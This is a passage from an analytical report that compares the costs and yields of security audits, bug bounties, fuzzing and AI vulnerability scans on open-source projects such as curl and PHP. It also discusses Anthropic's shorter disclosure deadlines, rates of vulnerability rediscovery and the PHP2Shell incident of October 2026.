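A few maintainers are leaving. Daniel Gustafsson stepped down from curl's security team in October, and the maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop working on it from April 2027. Stenberg doesn't attribute either departure to AI, but losing the Mbed TLS maintainers still matters for security because there may be nobody to fix flaws found after they leave. curl plans to drop support for the library in spring 2027 unless a new team takes over.

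### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that maintainers will have less time to fix flaws that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027.

| | Current limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high or critical flaw after reporting it | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
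| Asking an outside coordinator for help if nobody answers | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic argues that the old limits assumed people would write every fix by hand and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. Models can now help write fixes, and different models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. If an attacker finds it while the maintainers are working on a patch, keeping the flaw secret helps only the attacker.

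The benefit of the shorter deadline depends on how often other people find the same flaws. Anthropic says such rediscovery is becoming more common but gives no figure. The table below assumes a constant daily chance of rediscovery. The first row uses an older estimate of 5.7% a year, cited by Lbath and colleagues, and the other two use hypothetical rates.

| Chance of rediscovery within a year | Within 90 days | Within 30 days |
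|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 16% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 43% | 17% |

Fixing a flaw 60 days sooner would have avoided a rediscovery in about 1% of cases at the old rediscovery rate, compared with about a quarter of cases at the highest rate. The argument for fixing flaws quickly is much stronger if AI has made rediscovery common, as Kroah-Hartman's experience with the Linux kernel suggests.

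But a shorter deadline achieves this only if the fix comes sooner. If a volunteer needs 60 days either way, Anthropic will publish the flaw after 30, and attackers will have a month to use it before the fix. Many projects also release on a schedule. curl normally releases every eight weeks, so even if its maintainers patched every flaw instantly, only 54% of fixes would ship in a scheduled release within 30 days of the report. For the rest, the maintainers would have to make an extra release or leave users without a fix after the flaw is public.

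curl's one high-severity flaw of 2026 shows how tight the new limit is. An Anthropic researcher reported it on 15 September, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. They moved the next release forward by two weeks and published the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. On the original schedule, it would have taken 43 days. This was an experienced team with a full-time lead developer. OpenSSL took 44 days to release its fix for the encrypted-message flaw.

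Some projects can't meet even the present 90-day limit. Anthropic has not yet published some serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago, and it plans to do so after giving the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already remained unfixed past a deadline three times as long as the new one. If the maintainers lacked the time, a threat of publication won't give them more. It may persuade companies that depend on the code to help, but only if those companies hear about the problem.

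Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure and promises to include a patch or workaround where possible and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. It will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update and for flaws that require changes to an internet standard. The seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using stays the same.

### Reports that save work

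Finders can save maintainers much of the work by writing a good report. In his guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg asks finders to begin with a few sentences in their own words, include a program that triggers the flaw, identify the oldest affected version and propose a patch. Even a patch that gets "80% towards the target" helps, because it shows maintainers what the finder thinks is wrong.

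People who found a flaw used to struggle to build a program that demonstrated it, but Stenberg says that with AI this now takes "just a prompt or two". Reports rarely contain fixes, according to his October slides. When curl received proposed patches from OSS Scanner, a few were almost exactly right, but most repairs still needed a person to analyse the problem and write the fix.

The table below shows what better reports might save in the middle estimate. It assumes that a clear summary and a working demonstration halve assessment time, and that a tested patch saves two hours on a vulnerability and an hour and a half on an ordinary bug.

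| What the finder supplies | Average hours per report | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary report | 6.8 | – |
| A tested patch | 5.8 | 14% |
| A clear summary and demonstration | 4.8 | 29% |
| All of these | 3.8 | 43% |

A patch submitted with a vulnerability report saves maintainers only limited time, because most of the work is assessing the report. This fits Stenberg's experience that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Maintainers also still have to publish the advisory and the release.

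AISLE provides the best example of helpful reporting at curl. In September 2026, the company reported 160 bugs it had found while searching for vulnerabilities. It explained them well and supplied patches for many. Because AISLE didn't call the bugs vulnerabilities, the maintainers could skip the advisories and fix whichever bugs they wanted, in any order and with no deadline, according to *Daniel's week* for September 25, 2026. One of AISLE's researchers, Joshua Rogers, had also become the fourth most frequent author of changes to curl that year.

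Google's CodeMender supplied 72 fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025 (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*), but a maintainer still has to judge each one before accepting it.

Better reports wouldn't keep the workload manageable if the volume kept rising. At ten reports a day, maintainers would need about 14,000 hours a year to handle them, or nearly eight full-time jobs, even if every report included everything Stenberg asks for.

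## The methods compared on the same code and on one scale

OSTIF's auditors, the Commission's bounty hunters, Google's fuzzers and Anthropic's models mostly searched different programs, so differences in price may only reflect the code they searched. curl is the closest to a controlled comparison because it has had paid audits, a bounty, years of fuzzing and several AI scans, and the same small team judged most of the results.

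### Audits and a bounty at curl

Mozilla paid for curl's first audit in 2016. Stenberg asked for it because he felt the project might be missing something (*curl security audit*, 2016). Five testers from the German firm Cure53 worked over 20 days and reported 23 issues, nine of them security flaws, according to SecurityWeek. curl's developers merged two of the nine into one and classed another as an ordinary bug, which left seven vulnerabilities. The auditors had rated four of them high severity.

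No price is public, but the hours worked give a rough estimate. The testers worked 160 hours if the 20 days were their combined effort, or 800 if all five worked every day. At the $253 an hour that OSTIF's 2024 audits cost, the work would have cost $40,000 to $202,000, or $10,000 to $51,000 per high-severity flaw.

The next audit, in 2022, found much less. OpenSSF paid for it, OSTIF arranged it and Trail of Bits did the work. Trail of Bits' *cURL* (2022) lists 9.5 weeks of effort and 14 findings, two of them high-severity. Stenberg (2022), in *The 2022 curl security audit*, counts two CVEs. One of those came from a fuzzer that the auditors had left running after they finished their report, so only one of the 14 findings became a CVE.

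At the same hourly rate, the audit's 9.5 weeks cost about $96,000, or $48,000 for each finding the auditors rated serious. By curl's own ratings, the cost per serious finding is at least $96,000, because at most one high-severity flaw can have come from this audit. The project published only two such flaws between 2021 and September 2026, the later one in 2023 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

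curl also lists a 2024 audit of its code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol. This is probably the curl audit in OSTIF's work for the Sovereign Tech Agency, which produced two informational findings. The seven audits in that programme cost an average of $67,000.

The bounty has better records. curl received 477 reports in the program's first five and a half years, from April 2019. Stenberg counts 73 confirmed vulnerabilities (15%), 92 ordinary bugs and 311 reports that described neither in *curl bug-bounty stats*. Three of the vulnerabilities were high severity and none was critical. Rewards totaled $84,260 for 69 CVEs, an average of $1,220. One person, Harry Sintonen, earned 25 of the 69 rewards, so the yield depended heavily on a few skilled people. By the time the bounty closed in January 2026, it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000.

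The rewards alone cost about $28,000 per high-severity flaw, and adding the maintainers' time roughly triples that. Stenberg writes that the team usually dismissed bad reports within minutes, so this estimate allows a quarter of an hour for each of those and four hours for each of the others. It also uses the previous section's middle figures of ten hours to fix a vulnerability, three hours to fix an ordinary bug and $100 an hour. The work then comes to about 1,740 hours, which brings the total with rewards to $259,000, or $86,000 per high-severity flaw. If the bad reports had also taken four hours each, the cost per flaw would be $125,000.

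### AI scans of curl

curl had already used several AI tools when someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned it in May 2026. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent a number of hours on them, as Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes. Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. The last was a real vulnerability of low severity. The scan also found about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them.

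AISLE's searches found far more. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the company with 35 CVEs in about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl, though none was high severity. The price is unknown, but several AISLE engineers spent a lot of time on the work. Even one engineer working half-time for a year would cost $150,000 at the salary assumed earlier for Google's staff, or about $4,300 per CVE before computing costs.

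Something close to a direct test took place in August 2026. Stenberg posted on the 24th that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then searched the code and sent 29 reports. Six became CVEs, all low severity, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). AISLE says one of the others was a false positive and the rest were valid minor bugs.

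Fort points out that Stenberg had published the other tools' results before AISLE began, so nobody could have adjusted the baseline afterwards. This strengthens the comparison, but curl had been fixing what Mythos found since May, and AISLE had recently improved its own system, so the test compared a repeated search with a partly new one. Nobody reported how much computing power either side used.

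Three weeks later, an Anthropic researcher, Luna Tong, used OSS Scanner to find the only high-severity flaw the curl project has published in 2026. When curl uploads a file over HTTP/2, a malicious server can interrupt the transfer so that curl uses memory it has already released. The server can fill that memory with its own data and, in the worst case, make curl run the attacker's code. Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely, because the upload must be about the right size and the attacker has to predict how the victim's program arranges its memory. The team therefore rated the flaw high rather than critical. It was the most serious of the flaws that AISLE and Anthropic found, although AISLE found many more.

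OSS Scanner's later batch for curl was much less useful. VulnCheck counted 19 rejections among 34 reports before the curl team had finished its review. The team ultimately confirmed five of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, all low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one proposed a repair that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. At the previous section's middle rates, handling these reports took about 340 hours, worth $34,000, and led to no serious fixes.

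The table leaves a cell empty where no usable figure is public.

| Search of curl | Cost of search | Reports or findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure53 audit, 2016 | | 23 | 7 | 4 |
| Trail of Bits audit, 2022 | | 14 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| HTTP/3 audit, 2024 | | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bounty, first 5.5 years | $84,260 | 477 | 73 | 3 |
| OSS-Fuzz | | | | |
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | | 5 | 1 | 0 |
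| AISLE, 2025–2026 | | | 35 | 0 |
| Anthropic researcher, September 2026 | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OSS Scanner batch, November 2026 | | 45 | 5 | 0 |

### Why the curl results can't rank the methods

Each search began after earlier searches had removed some of the bugs. Before the Mythos scan, AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Stenberg considers it natural that the first tools found more, since there were more bugs left and they were easier to find. Mythos would surely have found more than one vulnerability if it had gone first. The same goes for the 2022 auditors, who came after Cure53 and three years of bounty hunters.

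New code partly offsets this, because curl's developers merge several bug fixes a day and sometimes introduce new flaws. The *CVEs* for curl list the affected versions, which helps separate old flaws from new ones. Of the nine vulnerabilities curl published on 2 September 2026, six had been in the code since before the 2022 audit. Three of those dated from 2015, so Cure53 had missed them as well. Human auditors could have found these six, but only AI-era searches did. However, five were low severity and one was medium, and the auditors may have spent their limited hours on code where a mistake would do more damage.

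Later searches also benefited from more attention to curl. The project received about seven reports a month during the bounty's first five and a half years, and more than one a day by May 2026. According to AISLE (2026), Stenberg's post about the Mythos scan prompted a wave of research on curl. By mid-November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, more than the bounty produced in those five and a half years. It is impossible to say how much of the increase came from better tools and how much from more people using them.

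Stenberg says that the curl team has also become stricter about what it calls a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the OSS Scanner reports it rejected in November might have counted a year earlier. The stricter standard makes the newest scans look worse than the older ones.

The lack of serious findings isn't unique to AI. Stenberg had noticed in the bounty's statistics that reports were becoming less severe. He thought this was because more people were looking harder and the project was introducing fewer serious flaws.

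The curl data provide only weak evidence about OSS-Fuzz. Stenberg judges that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 curl vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026. Those are roughly the kind of flaw that a fuzzer with a memory checker can detect. It would have difficulty detecting most of the other 67 however long it ran, so many vulnerabilities remained for other methods to find after years of fuzzing.

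### All four methods on one scale

Because the evidence from curl is inconclusive, the best available comparison uses larger programmes and adds the missing labour costs at the same rates. The estimates below assume that a maintainer's time is worth $100 an hour and that it takes 20 hours to fix a serious flaw, ten to fix a lesser one and four to assess an unfiltered report.

**Audits.** The ten audits that Amazon and the Eclipse Foundation paid for are a reasonable central case, because their fees of $38,900 per serious fix are the median of OSTIF's seven published sets of figures. They led to 19 serious fixes and 69 lesser ones, which would take maintainers 1,070 hours, or $107,000 at $100 an hour. Adding this to the $740,000 in fees brings the cost to $44,600 per serious fix. The auditors' fees already cover most of the triage.

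CNCF's audits are at the cheap end, costing at least $22,900 per serious fix, or $28,500 with the same $5,600 added for maintainers' work. OSTIF's work in 2025 is at the expensive end. It cost $2.8 million and led to 16 serious fixes and about 179 lesser ones. Maintainers' time on these fixes would add $211,000, bringing the cost to $188,000 per serious fix.

**Bounties.** The Commission's rewards came to about $221,000 at $1.10 to the euro. Assessing 633 reports and fixing 26 serious flaws and 169 lesser ones would take maintainers 4,740 hours. That brings the cost to $26,700 per serious fix, or $67,000 counting everything the Commission allocated to security work. curl's bounty came to between $86,000 and $125,000.

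**OSS-Fuzz.** The earlier estimate of $13,000 to $57,000 already includes the maintainers' fixes. It has no quoted price to compare with.

**AI scans.** Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects is the only scan large enough to use in this comparison, and its computing cost is unknown. It would be about $0.2 million at $183 per project, the average in Korda and Evron's test, or $20 million at $20,000 per project, the amount Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. The outside firms checked 6,376 candidates, and the estimate allows two to 16 hours for each at $150 an hour.

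So far, maintainers have acknowledged 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws, of which about 320 were probably serious. The table also includes a more hopeful scenario in which they eventually fix 77% of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, the same share that was fixed of OSS-Fuzz's bugs. If a third of the fixed flaws are serious, as was true of the reports sent by May, maintainers would fix about 1,300 serious flaws.

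| | Patches so far, low | Patches so far, high | Backlog mostly fixed, low | Backlog mostly fixed, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $0.2m | $20.0m | $0.2m | $20.0m |
| Outside checks | $1.9m | $15.3m | $1.9m | $15.3m |
| Maintainers' time | $2.4m | $2.4m | $7.3m | $7.3m |
| Total, before rounding | $4.5m | $37.7m | $9.3m | $42.6m |
| Serious fixes | 320 | 320 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Cost per serious fix | $14,000 | $118,000 | $7,200 | $33,000 |

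Maintainers' time triples if they fix most of the backlog, but the other costs stay the same.

The next table puts the four methods together. The last column divides the top of each range by the bottom.

| Method | Quoted cost | What the quote counts | Cost per serious fix with all labour | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSTIF audits | $3,700 | A fixed vulnerability of any severity, or a tool (2024) | $28,500–$188,000 | 6.6 times |
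| Bounties | $1,220 | The reward for a curl vulnerability of any severity | $26,700–$125,000 | 4.7 times |
| OSS-Fuzz | | | $13,000–$57,000 | 4.4 times |
| AI scans, patches so far | $417–$833 | Computing per unchecked finding in OpenBSD, at most | $14,000–$118,000 | 8.4 times |
| AI scans, backlog mostly fixed | | | $7,200–$33,000 | 4.6 times |

All of the ranges overlap, so the data don't support a firm ranking. They also don't confirm the large advantage that the quoted prices suggest. An OpenBSD finding costs about a fifth as much as one of OSTIF's fixes or tools, but based on patches so far, AI scans may cost between one-thirteenth and four times as much as audits per serious fix.

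A narrow range doesn't mean the data is good. The OSS-Fuzz range is narrow but depends on guesses about Google's machines and staff, while the audit range is wide because OSTIF has published enough results to show how much projects differ. The ranges also don't account for differences in the code each method searched. Many of Anthropic's 1,000 projects had probably never had a professional review, so bugs should have been easier to find in them than in the projects sponsors usually choose for an audit.

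### When an AI scan costs as much as an audit

A sponsor who is considering a scan of one library can turn the question around and ask how badly it would have to go before an audit was the better buy. The invented example had a $20,000 scan and 40 candidates, with a third of the real flaws serious and every lesser flaw fixed. If *t* is the true-positive rate, *f* the fix rate for serious flaws and *h* the hours of checking per candidate, then

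cost per serious fix = ($20,000 + $6,000*h*) ÷ (13.3 × *t* × *f*) + $2,000 + $2,000 ÷ *f*

The first term is the cost of scanning and checking divided by the number of serious fixes. The second is the cost of repairing the serious flaw, and the third is the cost of repairing the two lesser flaws found with each serious one. With the example's values (90%, 75% and eight hours), the formula gives the same $12,200 as before.

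Each break-even point is the value of one number at which the result equals the cost of an audit, with the other numbers kept as in the example.

| Audit's cost per serious fix | Break-even true-positive rate | Break-even fix rate | Break-even checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $28,500 (cheapest) | 29% | 29% | 32 hours |
| $44,600 (central) | 17% | 18% | 57 hours |
| $188,000 (most expensive) | 4% | 4% | 272 hours |

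The scan would still cost less per serious fix than the audit if any one number were much worse than in the central case, but it has less room for error when several are worse together. With a true-positive rate of 60% and a fix rate of 25%, neither of which is a serious problem alone, the scan costs $44,000 per serious fix, almost the same as the audit.

The scan is unlikely to fall short on its true-positive rate or checking time. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the Anthropic candidates they checked, and no published account gives a checking time near 57 hours per candidate. But only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November had a patch, below the 18% fix rate the scan needs to match a typical audit. If maintainers left lesser flaws unfixed at the same rate, they would save some time and the threshold would drop to 14%, still above 12%. By this measure, a scan whose findings go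 into a long queue is slightly less cost-effective than a typical audit, at least until maintainers get to them.

The share of real flaws that are serious matters just as much. The example assumes a third. If that share fell below about 9% and nothing else changed, the scan would cost more per serious fix than the central audit. At curl, only one of the 69 vulnerabilities published between January and mid-October 2026 was high severity. A scan with that share would cost about $266,000 per serious fix. An audit of curl might do no better, since the HTTP/3 auditors found nothing serious, and on code this clean, a sponsor is mostly paying for confirmation that little is wrong.

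### What an audit leaves behind

Confirming that code is sound has some value, which the cost per fix doesn't measure. Stenberg says audits help prove curl's quality to outsiders and check for blind spots in its code and development process. A company deciding whether to build a product on a library can read an audit report and see what the specialists examined. A scan that reports no problems is harder to interpret, as the events of August 2026 showed.

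Audits also produce benefits that a count of vulnerabilities leaves out. In 2022, Trail of Bits gave curl a threat model and an analysis of its tests, and its audit led curl to print a warning when people use the `--ssl` option. Tools from an audit can also remain useful after the contract ends. The fuzzer found the second CVE after the report was finished, so the sponsor's fee paid for that discovery too, although it is not among the 14 findings.

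AI scans also have by-products. AISLE found 160 other bugs in curl, all now fixed, and the Mythos report described about 20 very clearly. AI tools can also compare the code with the specification of an internet protocol, or check it for kinds of computers that the project's usual analysers can't cover. Fixing these bugs improves the software, but users will notice few of the fixes. Stenberg remarks that AI tends to find problems nobody has ever run into.

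### People and models together

Audits and AI scans are already becoming harder to tell apart. The curl project counts AISLE's work as its fifth external audit, and Stenberg attributes AISLE's success to the accuracy of its findings and the skilled people behind them. AISLE's staff have also written several dozen changes to curl, which makes the arrangement more like a long engagement with a security firm than a scan. This may explain why Stenberg welcomes AISLE's reports but thinks it reasonable to reconsider taking part in OSS Scanner if its findings stay so minor.

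People contribute most where a model lacks context. The person who ran the Mythos scan had the model recheck every finding against the source code, yet three of the five vulnerabilities it reported were documented behaviour. Maintainers could see this because they knew what the project promises its users. The curl developers also use AI to review proposed changes, but they still decide what to merge. A flaw caught before merging needs no advisory, backport or secrecy.

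The simplest way for a sponsor to combine the methods is to give the auditors an AI scanner. The audits funded by Amazon and the Eclipse Foundation cost $74,000 each and led to an average of 1.9 serious fixes. A $20,000 scan would raise the price to $94,000. If the auditors checked the scan's results within their existing hours, the scan would have to add one serious fix for every two audits, raising the average to 2.4, to keep the cost per serious fix the same.

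## What a fixed vulnerability is worth

The cost per serious fix lets a sponsor compare methods, but not decide whether any of them is worth paying for. A fix has value only if the flaw would otherwise have done harm:

expected benefit = (chance that attackers would have found and used the flaw before anyone else fixed it × harm they would have done) − harm from publishing the patch

The last term is there because attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs. Releasing a patch protects the people who install it but puts anyone who updates late in more danger than before the release.

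The numbers in this example are invented. A library on 100,000 servers contains a serious flaw, and its maintainers will replace the faulty code in three years anyway. If attackers find the flaw first, they break into 980 servers before anyone notices and another 20 after the patch comes out, because some owners update late. At $5,000 a server, the break-ins cost $5 million. If a defender finds the flaw first, only the 20 break-ins after the patch happen, and they cost $100,000.

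| Chance that attackers find and use it first | Expected harm avoided | Harm from publishing | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| 2% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 5% | $250,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| 20% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |

A typical audit costs about $44,600 per serious fix, so it pays for itself here if the chance is at least 3%. If the chance is 2%, even a free search would bring no benefit.

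### Rescorla's case against searching

Eric Rescorla, a specialist in internet security, argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that the real chance might be too low. If attackers find a flaw, they use it secretly until defenders notice, and then other attackers go after people who haven't installed the patch. If a defender finds it, only the second wave happens. Searching therefore pays only if

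*p* × (secret harm + harm after the patch) > harm after the patch

where *p* is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw. If people rarely find the same flaw twice, *p* is small, and publishing a patch mostly tells attackers about something they would never have noticed.

Rescorla also argued that an attacker needs only one way in, so fixing one flaw among many achieves little. He looked at how often people reported flaws in several operating systems and found no clear sign that the flaws were running out.

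*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested this on OpenBSD. It traced each flaw reported over seven and a half years to the version that introduced it. About 62% were already there when the study began, and the rate at which people reported these old flaws fell significantly. The supply was shrinking, but slowly, as the median old flaw took at least 2.6 years to be reported. The fall in reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. OpenBSD is a favourable case because its developers audit their code unusually thoroughly, but Mythos Preview still found a 27-year-old flaw in it.

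PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, shows less sign of running out of vulnerabilities. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws in October 2026 and seven more a month later. One of the seven resulted from an incomplete October fix.

### How often people find the same flaw twice

Two studies from 2017 give very different rates of rediscovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 secret flaws that had working attacks. They estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such a collection within a year, and that a flaw stays secret for almost seven years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and OpenSSL. They estimated that 15% to 20% of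 them were found independently by at least two people within a year.

The difference probably comes from the flaws each study examined. People who collect secret attacks prefer flaws that nobody else is likely to find, while public records cover popular code that many people search at once, often for rewards. Neither study measures how often attackers find a flaw that a defender also found, which is the rate the formula requires.

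The next table applies these rates to the example. It assumes that attackers make up a quarter of the people who would find the flaw next and that they always use it. The last row is hypothetical.

| Found again within a year | Found again within three years | Attackers find it first | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 16% | 4% | $100,000 |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 39% | 10% | $380,000 |
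| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 49% | 12% | $510,000 |
| 50% | 88% | 22% | $990,000 |

With these assumptions, searching pays even at RAND's rate. But if attackers made up only a tenth of the next finders, the benefit at that rate would be about −$19,000, and Rescorla would be right.

### What changes when everyone runs similar models

Rescorla's argument depends on different people finding different flaws. That assumption was reasonable when each researcher relied on particular skills and interests. Now many people use similar models to scan the same public code, so their findings should overlap more. Anthropic cites rising rediscovery as its reason for shortening disclosure deadlines.

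For example, the security firm Calif reported a critical flaw in PHP on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. But Calif was auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, so the timing was less of a coincidence than it looks. One famous case also can't show how often flaws are found more than once, because flaws found only once attract less attention.

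The duplicate counts from 2026 don't give one either. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 by November, but these are only repeats of Anthropic's own findings. Of the other 5,695 entries, 419 were withdrawn, the category that includes issues already known, so at most about 7% matched a known issue. That figure excludes flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

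PHP's records have a similar problem. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) says the team published 15 CVEs between July and mid-October and closed 106 other reports. Those 106 include duplicates, reports of things that weren't vulnerabilities and reports that nobody could reproduce, but Daubois doesn't give a figure for each.

More rediscovery also helps defenders, who may find a flaw before attackers do. In the example, attackers are first a quarter of the time when a flaw is rediscovered, so their chance of finding it before defenders can't exceed 25%, however many people search. Attackers' share of the searching therefore matters as much as the total amount. AI companies try to keep that share low by restricting their best security tools. PHP's team, for instance, checks reports with OpenAI's Daybreak Red, which is open only to approved defenders. These restrictions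 help for as long as attackers don't have equally good tools.

AI also makes it more dangerous to publish a patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to update. If attackers in the example broke into 200 late-updating servers instead of 20, publishing would cost $1 million. The fix would then be worthwhile only if attackers had at least a 17% chance of finding the flaw first. None of the 2017 rates is that high, but a 50% yearly rate is.

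This calculation is too pessimistic where rediscovery is common. If another defender would have published a patch a month later, people who update late would have faced the same danger. The sponsor's fix is less harmful in that case, but also less valuable, because someone else would soon have supplied it. So AI strengthens the case for fixing flaws quickly much more clearly than the case for funding another scan of code that others are already scanning.

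### Two exploited flaws out of 442

VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using two (0.45%) of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic. It considers this a reason to doubt Anthropic's warnings about how dangerous such flaws are.

The number is too small to show much. VulnCheck counted about 1% of all vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 as exploited. At that rate, four or five of the 442 would be expected to be exploited, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 18% of the time. Many of the 442 are also only a few months old, and victims don't notice every attack.

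Even a perfect count wouldn't show what the fixes achieved. Almost none of the flaws would appear on a list of exploited vulnerabilities whether every fix had stopped an attack or no attacker had ever cared about the flaws. Two do appear, but their fixes may still have protected everyone who installed them in time.

Distinguishing these possibilities would require tracking similar flaws that stay unfixed. Anthropic has almost 4,500 reported flaws without a patch, and its ledger locks in the details of each finding in advance, so it could publish how many of them other people also reported, or attackers exploited, before a patch arrived. That would be the best evidence yet on the first term of the benefit formula.

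### Comparisons with the cost of a data breach

Security companies often avoid this problem by comparing the price of an audit with the average cost of a data breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* put that average at $4.44 million. The audits funded by Amazon and the Eclipse Foundation cost $74,000 each, so by this comparison each returned 60 times its price.

A return of 60 times the price assumes that each audit prevents one breach that would certainly have happened. These audits led to fixes for an average of 1.9 serious flaws each. If attackers would have exploited 1% of those flaws, causing one breach per flaw, the expected saving is about $84,000 per audit, slightly more than the audit's price.

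The 1% is uncertain too. Attackers probably prefer serious flaws, which would raise it, and one flaw in a common library can lead to hundreds of breaches. But many breaches begin with a stolen password or a fraudulent email, which no audit of a library would prevent. IBM's average also covers only organisations that suffered a breach, so it doesn't measure how likely a breach was.

Most of the value of fixing vulnerabilities probably comes from very few of the fixes. If 99 fixes prevent nothing and one prevents $10 million of damage, the average fix is worth $100,000, though the typical one is worth nothing. A programme will therefore look wasteful beside a similar one that happens to fix the next Heartbleed, even if both made sensible choices.

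### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The two PHP flaws fixed on 21 October 2026, together called PHP2Shell, were rare cases of the kind that dominate such an average. In the worse one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could make PHP leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. On a common type of web server, a stranger could use this to run code before any of the website's own code ran.

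The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers, says the secrecy lasted until about two days before the planned release. On 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack that evening. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, but couldn't publish the fix immediately because operating-system makers were still preparing their packages.

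Most of the documented outages were precautions. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, some governments before the patch existed. Nintendo also shut down services while it dealt with the flaws. The known cases support a much smaller number than *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), which said "a large percentage of sites" had suddenly gone down.

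Amazon also recorded a real attack attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches were released, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that large-scale attempts began soon after the release. Nobody had confirmed a successful break-in by 23 October, but on 28 October Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. The mass break-ins that many people feared had not happened by the end of the month.

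The value of the search depends partly on how the attackers behind the 17 October attempt learned of the flaws. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that they either found the flaws themselves or stole the details. If they found them, the researchers' work came just in time and probably prevented a much longer secret campaign. If they stole the details, they had a head start only because defenders had gone looking. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

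The event also shows how many users can be late to update. Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that nearly 30 million servers still lacked the update two weeks later. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a much smaller count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer get updates. He also cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch.

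### Whether PHP shows underinvestment

Quintin, who works for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the episode "the perfect example" of why open source needs more money and people, although someone had already paid for an audit that led to the problem.

In 2024, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded PHP's first external security audit in years, which OSTIF arranged and Quarkslab carried out. While fixing one of the auditors' findings, a developer under contract to the PHP Foundation saw the first signs of the memory flaw. Nobody knew a practical way to attack it, and other problems looked more urgent. The security team worked out several possible fixes, but one kind would break existing programs, another could make PHP easier to crash, and a third required changes to many extensions written by outsiders. The team needed consensus and couldn't reach it, so work stopped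 and restarted for months. Greig writes that officials took no action in 2024, but the foundation's more detailed account describes repeated attempts that stalled.

The foundation blames both the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources. More developers would have eased the shortage without resolving the disagreement. The team is now moving to majority decisions, which cost nothing. Once the flaw became the top priority, several people worked on it full-time and eventually through weekends, and the fix came out 71 days after Calif's report. The foundation says this would have been impossible without its funding. But the reports had also proved how dangerous the flaw was, so it is hard to separate the effect of money from that of urgency.

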